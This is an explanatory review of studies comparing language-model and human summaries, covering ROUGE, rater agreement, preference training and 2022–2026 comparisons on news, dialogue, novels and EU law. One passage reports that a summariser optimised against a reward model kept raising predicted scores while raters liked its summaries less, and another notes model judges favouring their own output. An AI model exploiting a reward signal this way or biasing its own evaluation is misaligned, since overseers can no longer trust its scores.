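# Large language models and human summarisers: how their summaries compare, and whether model families differ once trained on similar data

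## How summaries are scored and compared

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly with news articles. The best programs for it are now large language models, such as GPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Their summaries read well enough that researchers disagree about whether people still write better ones. Researchers also disagree about whether it matters which developer's model one uses, once the models have trained on similar data.

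Studies that compare language models with human summarisers (people who write summaries) score the summaries in one of several ways. They may use raters (people who judge summaries), a formula that counts words, or another language model. These methods often give conflicting results.

### Copying and rephrasing

An extractive summary copies the most important sentences of the source and strings them together. An abstractive summary rephrases the source, and may fuse several sentences into one or state something that the source only implies. Most summaries do some of each. One measure of the mix is the copy rate, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) reported copy rates of 45% for human-written summaries and between 76% and 80% for its own models, on a newswire collection with very short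 summaries.

Copying sentences from the source is safer than rephrasing them, although a copied sentence that begins with "He" may seem to refer to the wrong person if the summary omits the sentence before it. Rephrasing can make a summary more concise, but it also gives the writer more chances to make mistakes.

### What raters look for

Raters usually judge one quality at a time. Faithfulness is whether the source text supports the summary's claims. Informativeness is how much of the source's important content the summary includes; some studies rate relevance, a related quality. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and conciseness is the absence of repetition and padding.

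A summary can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a newspaper reports that a court has struck down a tax, the summary "A court made a ruling" is faithful but tells the reader almost nothing. A summary can also include outside content (papers call it extrinsic), which is any statement that is not in the source. For example, it might say that the tax dated from 2019 when the report gives no date. That date may be true or invented. A rater who checks only the source has to mark it as unsupported either way, but a rater who may look things up can accept it if it is true. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, told their raters to check each claim against the source first, and then to consult outside references where a claim rested on widely accepted general knowledge.

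Liu and colleagues' raters scored each quality from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of the points on the scale. For informativeness, a 1 means that the summary misses most of the key points, a 3 means that it covers the most important ones but drops several secondary details, and a 5 means that it leaves out nothing that would change the reader's understanding. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) used the same five-point scale for coherence and relevance but had raters mark faithfulness as yes or no, so its faithfulness scores run from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no mark cannot distinguish one small error from wholesale fabrication, whereas a summary with one or two imprecise statements still earns a 3 on Liu and colleagues' scale.

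### Where reference summaries come from

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have long scored summaries automatically. A program measures how closely a new summary resembles the reference summary, a human-made text that the dataset supplies for each article. Two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have been standard for this. Their reference summaries are text that news sites had already published for their readers, not to test summarisers.

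The CNN/DailyMail dataset was first built to test reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, along with the bullet-point highlights published with each. They turned the bullets into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one name at a time. For example, a model might have to identify the producer who would not press charges against the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson. A year later, *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* restored the bullets to their original order and treated each list as a multi-sentence summary, although editors had not meant the separate points to be read as a paragraph. These reference summaries average 53 words, and the articles average 766.

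Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's own author. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the text to summarise. *XL-Sum* (2021), a later dataset of BBC articles in 44 languages, describes XSum the same way. The reference can contain facts that are missing from the text, because a reporter who has given a person's full name or age in the opening sentence has no need to repeat it later. Raters have since judged the references in both datasets to be poor.

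The reference summaries in the two sets also differ in how much they rephrase the articles. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in XSum's references do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For two-word sequences, the figures are about 83% and 54%.

### ROUGE

The usual program for measuring resemblance to a reference is ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, looks at single words. Precision is the share of the new summary's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the new summary. Recall alone would unfairly favour long summaries, as *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* points out, so researchers now generally report the F score, which balances the two:

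F = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The court struck down the new tax", which has seven words. One model writes "Judges struck down the tax", which shares four of its five words with the reference, so its F score is 8/12, or 0.67. Another model writes "The court upheld the new tax", which is false. It shares five of its six words with the reference, so it gets a higher F score of 10/13, or 0.77.

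Other versions of ROUGE also score the false summary above the true one. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences and gives the true summary 0.40 and the false one 0.55. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and here it gives the same scores as ROUGE-1. ROUGE gives "upheld" no more weight than any other word, so reversing the meaning of the sentence removed only one matching word, while the harmless change from "the court" to "judges" removed more.

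A score also means little unless you know which dataset it comes from. Narayan and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.41 on Daily Mail articles by copying the first four sentences, but only 0.16 on XSum articles by copying the first remaining sentence. Much of that gap arises because XSum's reference summaries rephrase the articles more heavily.

One contrived sentence about a tax does not show that ROUGE is useless on average over hundreds of articles. To find out whether it is, researchers compare ROUGE's ranking of a set of systems with the raters' ranking, usually using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If raters rank four systems A, B, C, D and ROUGE ranks them B, A, C, D, the rankings disagree on one of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6,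 or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

ROUGE-L agreed fairly well with rated relevance on CNN/DailyMail, where Zhang and colleagues found a tau of 0.72 between the two. Ignoring ties, that means ROUGE-L put about 86% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the raters did. Even there, it gave higher scores to models trained specially on the dataset than to general-purpose ones, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a mistake. On XSum, tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems that scored higher on ROUGE-L tended, if anything, to be less faithful. This can happen because the XSum references are themselves often unfaithful to the article, and a system can score higher by resembling them.

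### Rankings, agreement and model judges

Instead of scoring each summary separately, raters can put several in order. Researchers then usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one summary ranks above another, with ties split evenly. Suppose three raters each rank a human summary and the summaries of two models:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Model A | Model B |
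| 2 | Model A | Human | Model B |
| 3 | Human | Model B | Model A |

Two of the three raters prefer the human summary to Model A's, a win rate of 0.67, and all three prefer it to Model B's, a win rate of 1.00. If the second rater had judged the human summary and Model A's equal, the tie would have counted as half a win and raised the first figure to 0.83. A win rate does not measure the margin, so a summary that every rater finds very slightly better gets the same 1.00 as one that every rater finds far better.

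Ratings and rankings are useful only if different raters give similar ones. The standard check is Krippendorff's alpha, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If two raters mark four summaries as faithful or not and differ on one, Dₒ is 0.25. If their eight marks are five "yes" and three "no", two marks drawn at random would differ 15 times in 28, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 ÷ (15/28), or 0.53. With scores from 1 to 5, the calculation can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

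An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture*, a study of how people rate movement, restates the usual thresholds: below 0.67 is too low for reliable conclusions, 0.67 to 0.80 allows tentative ones, and 0.80 or more counts as reliable. It also warns against applying them mechanically when nearly all the marks fall in one category. If two raters both mark nine summaries out of ten as faithful and split on the tenth, they agree 90% of the time but their alpha is exactly 0, because with 19 "yes" marks out of 20, chance alone would produce that much agreement. This is a problem for faithfulness marks because modern models make few blatant errors in short news summaries.

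Liu and colleagues report alphas between 0.70 and 0.84 for their four qualities on five datasets. Only two of the twenty values reach 0.80, both for informativeness. They calculated these figures after removing raters whose scores differed too much from the others', which probably raised the alphas somewhat.

A model judge, a language model that scores or ranks summaries, is the cheapest substitute for a human rater. Liu and colleagues collected human ratings for 1,820 source texts and model judgements for 11,499, giving the judges nearly the same written instructions as the raters. Model judges have biases, including a tendency to favour their own output, so Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ranking of its own summaries and averaged the rankings from the other four.

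### How a model is made, and what "similar data" means

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had only been pretrained to summarise an article about a £140,000 handbag. It wrote a summary containing a factual error, then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?"

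Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as pairs of articles and reference summaries. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of request, so that the model does what the user asks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters and no examples to follow scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, well above the 2.65 for the version with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

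A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Models in a family differ in size and date but usually share much of their data and training methods. Two families can differ in all of these and in network design at once, so a gap between their scores is not enough alone to tell which difference caused it.

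One way to narrow this down is to compare models trained on similar data, but researchers use that phrase for quite different situations. In the strictest sense, the models share their pretraining text. Testing this cleanly requires training several models from scratch on the same text, which is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it with commercial models whose developers keep the data private. Partial overlap is much easier to find, since all the large developers use text from the public web. Liu and colleagues think it likely that many models were pretrained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

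More often, the models share only their fine-tuning examples, and their pretraining still differs. Researchers with access to the models' parameters can train each one further on the same articles and summaries before comparing their scores, a procedure called train-before-test. If a gap between models closes after this fine-tuning, much of it probably came from unequal preparation for the task. If the gap remains, the models' design or earlier training is the more likely cause.

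Sometimes the models share only a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model along with the request. This is not strictly training, since the parameters don't change and the effect ends with the request, but it can still change the output a good deal. Zhang and colleagues showed their best instruction-tuned GPT-3 model five XSum articles with reference summaries before asking for a new summary. Its faithfulness score on that dataset fell from 0.97 with no examples to 0.77 with five.

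## The case that models match or beat human summarisers

A model that learns by imitating reference summaries also learns their faults. Training it on people's judgements of summaries instead can avoid this. Picking the better of two summaries is usually easier than writing a good one, so a model trained on such choices might write better summaries than the people who made the choices.

Some researchers who think that models have caught up with people claim only that readers like a good model's summaries about as much as a paid writer's. Others go further and claim that model summaries now beat human-written ones on nearly every kind of text, so most traditional research on summarisation no longer serves a purpose.

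### Training on preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of training at OpenAI on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Reddit users often add a very short summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) to their posts, and the researchers used these as the reference summaries.

Raters read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 such choices. They then trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers summary A to summary B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

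P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Finally, they adjusted the summarising model so that its summaries earned higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they had started with. When they let the model stray further, the predicted scores kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, because the reward model had learned from ordinary summaries and was unreliable on unusual ones.

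With a sensible penalty, raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. Raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time, even after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for their greater length. When raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of this model's summaries and 23% of the posters'.

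Reddit posters are not a demanding standard, however. They write for strangers, probably in a hurry, and they already know the story. In one example, someone who had a girlfriend for three years but never went on an actual date asks for advice before their first one. The poster's summary calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which could easily mislead a reader who hasn't seen the post. The model's version begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", which is clearer and more informative.

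Stiennon and colleagues also tried the larger model on CNN/DailyMail articles without any training on news. Its summaries came close to the quality of the reference summaries but did not beat them. The references were not a high standard, since the same raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 on 200 recent articles from CNN and the BBC. For each article, three readers compared its summary with those of two other models, BRIO and T0, and picked the best and the worst. BRIO was the leading model fine-tuned on the standard news datasets, while T0 had been trained on many tasks, including summarisation. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO, and for 57% of the BBC articles, against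 30% for T0.

Readers in this experiment preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of models that had learned from reference summaries, but the experiment did not compare GPT-3 with a person. ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On XSum articles, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.21, while BRIO had 0.41. This disagreement helped the case for models, because it meant that years of ROUGE scores could not establish how good they were.

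The three readers often disagreed, though. GPT-3's summary was their unanimous choice as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and BRIO's was at least one reader's choice for more than 60% of the CNN articles. Goyal and colleagues had deliberately not defined a good summary, and asked readers to judge by what they would like to see while browsing the web.

### Freelance writers against GPT-3

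Unlike the researchers in these two studies, Zhang and colleagues paid people to write careful summaries. They began by having raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, score summaries from ten language models and two fine-tuned ones, along with the datasets' own reference summaries. On XSum, raters judged only 37% of the references faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries from the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. On CNN/DailyMail, the references scored 3.20 for coherence and the same model's summaries scored 4.15.

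Zhang and colleagues concluded that the references say little about how well people can summarise, so they hired six freelancers with experience of writing blog posts, product descriptions and similar text. The freelancers first had to pass a trial round of five articles. Three of them then summarised each of 100 news articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, at $4 an article. Zhang and colleagues estimated that each summary would take 12 to 15 minutes. Raters scored a random 100 of the results:

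| Summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Best instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Reference summaries | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The freelancers were slightly ahead on coherence, and GPT-3 was slightly ahead on faithfulness and relevance. Both were far ahead of the references. If Zhang and colleagues had compared GPT-3 only with the references, they would have found a large advantage over human writers, but that advantage almost disappears against paid writers with clear instructions.

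The table's comparison is not quite like for like, because GPT-3's scores came from the earlier round. In that round it wrote three sentences for each CNN/DailyMail article and one for each XSum article, whereas the freelancers wrote about 50 words per article for both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with summaries of matching length. GPT-3 tended to overrun its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words and got an average of 52, against 53 for the freelancers. Six raters compared 100 pairs without knowing who or what had written each summary. Overall, they preferred the two kinds equally, and they judged the freelancers' summaries more informative 51.1% of the time.

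Krippendorff's alpha for the raters' overall preferences was only 0.07, so they agreed barely more than they would have by chance. For informativeness it was 0.32, still far below the usual threshold of 0.67. The summaries may have been so close in quality that raters were more or less guessing, or the raters may have had different tastes. If three raters always preferred GPT-3 and three always preferred the freelancers, the total would be an even split although no rater thought the two equal. Zhang and colleagues found some support for the explanation based on taste, since individual raters leaned consistently one way or the other. So "on par" here describes an average over readers, and a particular reader may well have a clear favourite.

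GPT-3 copied much more from the articles than the freelancers did. Its copy rate was 92%, against 81% for the freelancers. The difference in density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies, was much larger: 12.1 words for GPT-3 and 2.07 for the freelancers. GPT-3 mostly stitched together stretches of the original, while the freelancers rephrased nearly everything without being told to. In ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues analysed by hand, GPT-3 sometimes copied a whole sentence, and the freelancers never did.

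One of the six raters had also written summaries for the study. This person rephrased heavily when writing, with a density of 2.5, but preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time when rating. One rater is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea behind training on preferences. If people's taste in summaries differs from how they write them, a model trained on their choices can suit that taste better than one trained on their writing.

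I would not stretch this result beyond its setting.

The freelancers were competent writers but not news editors, and the articles were short. The study shows that a model from 2022 could already match ordinary paid writers on an easy kind of text.

### Instruction tuning and size

Zhang and colleagues also found that size mostly did not explain why some models summarised so much better than others. With no examples in the prompt, the smallest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model beat the largest untuned one for coherence on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

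Among the instruction-tuned models, increasing size beyond 6.7 billion parameters helped little. Faithfulness on XSum rose from 0.81 at 350 million parameters to 0.96 at 6.7 billion, but only to 0.97 at 175 billion. Relevance on CNN/DailyMail was 4.59 at 6.7 billion and 4.60 at 175 billion. These sizes are partly guesswork, because Zhang and colleagues inferred them from the names OpenAI gave its products.

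Examples in the prompt made up for much of the missing instruction tuning. When Zhang and colleagues showed the largest untuned GPT-3 five articles with summaries, the coherence score of its CNN/DailyMail summaries rose from 2.65 to 3.95, close to the tuned version's 4.13. This suggests the untuned model could already summarise fairly well and mainly needed to be shown the task.

It is less clear which part of instruction tuning improves the summaries. Zhang and colleagues suggest three candidates: better summaries in the training data, learning from human preferences as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, and practice on a wide range of tasks. They could not separate the effects of these because OpenAI had not published the details of its training.

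### Dialogue, code and other kinds of text

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) make the boldest version of the case in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They reviewed 100 recent summarisation papers and found that about 70% mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. They argue that models such as GPT-4 have made most work of this kind unnecessary.

Their evidence covers five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue and computer code, and summarising English news in Chinese. For each task they collected 50 new items, recent enough that the GPT models should not have seen them in training. Two graduate students per task compared every pair of summaries of each item. Each single news article, for example, had six summaries, from three GPT models, two smaller fine-tuned models and a human, which makes 15 comparisons. The GPT models beat the human-written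 summaries in all five tasks. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.558 (like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance).

Pu and colleagues then had annotators count the sentences containing hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the source or do not appear in it. They also reported what share of these were outside content, from which one can work out the approximate counts:

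| Task | GPT-4: total | GPT-4: outside content | Human text: total | Human text: outside content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Several news articles | 5 | 2 | 62 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Code | 9 | 3 | 46 | 41 |

The human texts contained 151 hallucinations and GPT-4's contained 43, but 107 of the 151 are outside content, which may be true. Without outside content, the totals are 44 and 26, so GPT-4 is still ahead, but by much less. On code, GPT-4 made slightly more of these remaining errors than the human writers did, 6 against 5.

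The human texts contain so much outside content because Pu and colleagues followed the methods of existing datasets rather than asking people to read and summarise the 50 items. For single news articles, they took text that the Daily Mail website had published alongside the articles. Journalists who write such text can draw on anything they and their colleagues know, not just the article. For the Chinese summaries, Pu and colleagues ran the same English texts through Google Translate and had a graduate student in linguistics correct the result.

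Some of the human texts were hardly summaries. One dialogue was the transcript of a television news programme, and its human summary was a string of headlines separated by semicolons, beginning "Inside Sprawling Factory Fueling the Arsenal Of Ukraine's Defense". Raters unsurprisingly preferred GPT-4's full sentences, which explained what the factory makes and how much.

This seriously weakens the paper's conclusion. Pu and colleagues show that GPT-4's summaries are better than the reference texts researchers had been using, which is a good reason to stop treating those texts as a gold standard. They do not show that GPT-4 is better than a person summarising the same material. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers also comfortably beat the reference summaries, and GPT-3 only matched the freelancers. Pu and colleagues themselves say that future datasets will need summaries written by human experts.

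*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the datasets' references with summaries written by large models, on the grounds that these are better, and scored small models by how closely their summaries resembled the new references. This method is inexpensive and may well improve on the old references, but it cannot show whether a person would have written better summaries than the large models.

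### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent advantage for models. The researchers had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, ranging from chats between friends to screenplays and long business meetings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation, and four of the researchers ruled on facts it had proposed and then withdrawn. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then checked every summary.

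Zhou and colleagues report three percentages. Completeness is the share of the key facts that the summary contains, and so a measure of informativeness. Conciseness is the share of its sentences that carry a key fact. Faithfulness is the share of its individual claims that the conversation supports. They scored the datasets' human-written references in the same way:

| Summaries | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
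|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 39.1 | 65.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 96.4 |

GPT-5 was the best of the 28 models overall. Even GPT-4.1-nano, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the weakest, beat the human references on all three measures.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of conversation. For meetings, the references contained only 15% of the key facts, or about three out of a typical 19 or 20. Their writers were probably not trying to record everything important. Zhou and colleagues make the same point, describing many references as sparse, overly compressed or shaped by the conventions of their dataset.

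For doctor-patient conversations, where Zhou and colleagues point to expert writers and established formats, the human references contained 82% of the key facts. Only three of the 28 models included more, among them GPT-5 with 91%, so the claim that people trail even the weakest model doesn't hold for completeness here. The gap in faithfulness is harder to explain away, since the references scored only 84.6 and GPT-5 scored 96.5.

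Part of that gap could come from the checker. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 against human judgements on 120 summaries, and it was 87% accurate at deciding whether the source supported a claim, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. But models wrote all 120 summaries, so the test does not show how well it handles terse human notes. The checker may also be biased, since *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that model judges favour model-written summaries over human ones, especially when the two share few words. Zhou and colleagues kept the checking models separate from the models under test, but this would not remove a general preference for model-written text. However, they had the checker judge individual facts rather than choose between summaries, which should leave less room for such a bias.

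A smaller study makes a better case for parity, because both the writers and the raters were people working to clear instructions. *References Matter* (2025) used 48 documents from 12 genres, each with five human summaries written under detailed guidelines. Three master's students in computational linguistics scored these alongside the summaries of four models, with the order shuffled and the sources hidden. All scores are out of 5, and "consistency" is the study's term for faithfulness:

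| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |

Claude 3.5 equalled or beat the human average on every quality, though its leads were mostly small. The other three models each scored above the human average on some qualities and below it on others, and the two small models' summaries were clearly less faithful than the human ones. The students also named the best and worst of the nine summaries of each document. They picked Claude's as the best 17% of the time and any given human summary 9% of the time, compared with 11% if they had picked at random. They picked Claude's as the worst only 3% of the time, against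 10% for a human summary.

With 48 documents and three raters, the small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. But the study's human texts were written as summaries of the documents, which avoids the main weakness of Pu and colleagues' work. Liu and colleagues argue that asking raters for a single overall preference helps to explain earlier findings of parity. That objection applies only partly here, because the students scored each quality separately and the best model still came out level or slightly ahead.

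Studies of ordinary readers have found similar results. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants compared three versions of research abstracts. Human-written and model-written abstracts each won 27% to 28% of the votes, while human-written abstracts edited by a model won 45%. In medicine, *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026) reports that 133 patients responded much the same overall to ChatGPT's summaries and the originals.

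The preference for edited abstracts was strongest among participants who had information about how each version was produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Some of them may have been influenced as much by the idea of a person and a model working together as by the text. But participants also commented on the writing. One complained of punctuation errors in a human-written abstract, another thought a model-written one used too many specific terms, and a third praised an edited one for balancing clarity with technical depth.

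## The case that people still write better summaries

Many of the tests that favour models used short sources, such as a Reddit post or a news article, whose main point is easy to find. Researchers who think people still summarise better look at harder material, such as novels, legislation or ten differing reports of one event, where a summariser has to find the important parts and combine them. They also argue that smooth prose can hide how much a summary leaves out, so raters should score content separately from style.

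Liu and colleagues make the fullest case that people still write better summaries. Between March and May 2026 they had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) summarise sources from five datasets, and compared the results with each dataset's human summaries. Their raters judged summaries of 1,820 sources: 300 long extracts from Chinese web novels, 300 scientific papers to be summarised for lay readers, 200 sets of news articles about the same event, 300 recorded conference talks, and 720 EU legal texts, 30 in each of 24 languages.

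### Results from human raters

Three raters saw each source with six summaries in random order, and did not know that a human had written one of them. They scored each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summaries' win rates against the models ranged from 0.66 to 0.90.

On the five-point scales, the human summaries scored significantly higher than those of all five models for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. GPT and Claude were ahead on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. On conciseness, only the difference between Gemini and the human summaries was statistically significant.

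Half a point is a modest gap, equivalent to the human summaries scoring one point higher on half the items and the same on the rest. But the raters favoured the human summaries consistently, since no model beat them much more than a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found parity partly because they relied on single overall verdicts. The win rates fit poorly with this argument, since they also come from an overall ranking and the human summaries won easily. The human summaries may have done so well because raters ranked them only after scoring each summary for informativeness and faithfulness, which probably made them give content more weight than a casual reader would.

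Automatic checks mostly agreed with the raters. Model judges also preferred the human summaries. Four fact-checking programs, which split each summary into single claims and searched both the source and the web for support, scored the human summaries higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human lay science articles no longer scored higher when the programs could use only the source.

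Liu and colleagues also had each of the five models write an abstract of the team's own unpublished paper, and found eight errors in the abstracts. Claude's abstract gave the wrong name for the measure of agreement between raters and the wrong number of language measures (eight instead of seven). GPT's wrongly listed Claude, not GPT, as the model whose summaries were closest to the human ones. Few readers would notice such mistakes without checking the paper.

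At least one of the eight is debatable, though. According to Gemini's abstract, letting models judge their own summaries mainly inflates their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as the reverse of their finding, but in their own figures the shift is largest for faithfulness, averaging 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities.

### Where the human summaries came from

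Pu and colleagues' comparison was weaker because many of its human texts were not really summaries of the source. The main comparison here has a similar problem, and models even helped produce its human texts for the novels and the news.

For the novels in *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had several commercial models write a synopsis of each chapter. Human experts then picked out the key events, corrected any conflicts and rewrote the result in their own words, with a limit of 500 or 600 words. So on novels, the models worked alone and lost to people who had help from models.

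The news references come from *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, in which Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write questions that articles about the same event answer differently, and to extract the answers. People then checked the lists of questions and answers. These lists are not prose summaries, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how the lists became the human summaries that raters saw.

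People wrote the other reference summaries, but some of those writers knew much more than a model could learn from the source. The lay science articles come from the news site used for *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where editors revise articles contributed by the papers' authors or their institutions. For the talks, *What Is That Talk About?* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses the abstract of the paper that the speaker was presenting. An author already knows which results matter, which an ordinary summariser has to work out.

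Comparisons that use the EU's official summaries may underrate human writers. *EUR-Lex-Sum* (Aumiller, Chouhan and Gertz, 2022) found that 20% to 30% of these summaries cover several legal acts, but it paired each summary with only the longest act. Some of the human-written content is therefore missing from the source, and a strict rater could mark it as unsupported. The summaries in the other 23 languages were also translated from English, which may make them read less naturally.

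### The freshly written summaries

A smaller test avoids most of these problems. Liu and colleagues recruited 81 people to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, with the same instructions as the models. Raters scored them in the same way as before. The table gives the human lead over the average of the five models, first for the original references to the same 24 sources and then for the fresh summaries:

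| Source | Informativeness: original | Informativeness: fresh | Faithfulness: original | Faithfulness: fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| Lay science | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.45 |
| Several news articles | +0.38 | +0.44 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Conference talks | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| EU law | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.38 | +0.44 |

This is the best evidence in the paper, because these writers set out to do the same task as the models. The writers' lead widened everywhere, but only by 0.03 to 0.09 points, and with 24 items per dataset, any one of those changes could be due to chance. It matters more that the lead survived. The models kept a slight edge on coherence.

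The wider lead means only that the fresh human summaries scored slightly higher than the originals. One likely reason is that their writers had instructions listing what to include, such as the scope of a law and the date it takes effect. Liu and colleagues take the wider lead as a sign that the models had seen some of the original references in training, and that this had hidden part of the gap. The test can't show that, because both comparisons used the same model summaries, so any help a model got from memory was present in both.

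The fresh writers also had up to two hours for each summary, compared with an estimated 12 to 15 minutes to summarise each short news article in Zhang and colleagues' study. They could consult Wikipedia, academic papers and books, whereas the models had only the source. Outside reading could help a writer understand a difficult paper and avoid misreporting it. Because the writers had to meet the same entry criteria as the raters, they may have shared the raters' idea of a good summary.

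Even two hours is short for some of the novels. According to the instructions, the text may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, which would take most people several hours to read. Some of the writers must have skimmed, looked up the plot or had one of the shorter extracts. Liu and colleagues banned AI tools, but that is hard to enforce on people working online. The raters had to read just as much to judge whether a summary had missed anything important. I therefore trust the results on novels less than the others.

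### Other instructions, and a second attempt

Each model wrote one summary per source. At each step it picked the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), a method called greedy decoding, and it had to stop after 1,024 tokens. A user who wanted a better summary might instead ask the model to plan first or check its draft.

Liu and colleagues tried some of these options on 120 sources, 24 from each dataset. In one version, the model had to list the three to five most important claims and the evidence for each before writing. In another, it compared its draft with the source, looked for errors and omissions, and wrote a revised summary. The table shows how often raters preferred the human summary on each quality, so a figure below 0.50 favours the models:

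| Instructions to the model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Detailed instructions (main study) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| List claims and evidence first | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Check the draft and revise | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

People stayed ahead on informativeness and faithfulness throughout. Adding some randomness to the choice of words changed the figures by no more than 0.03.

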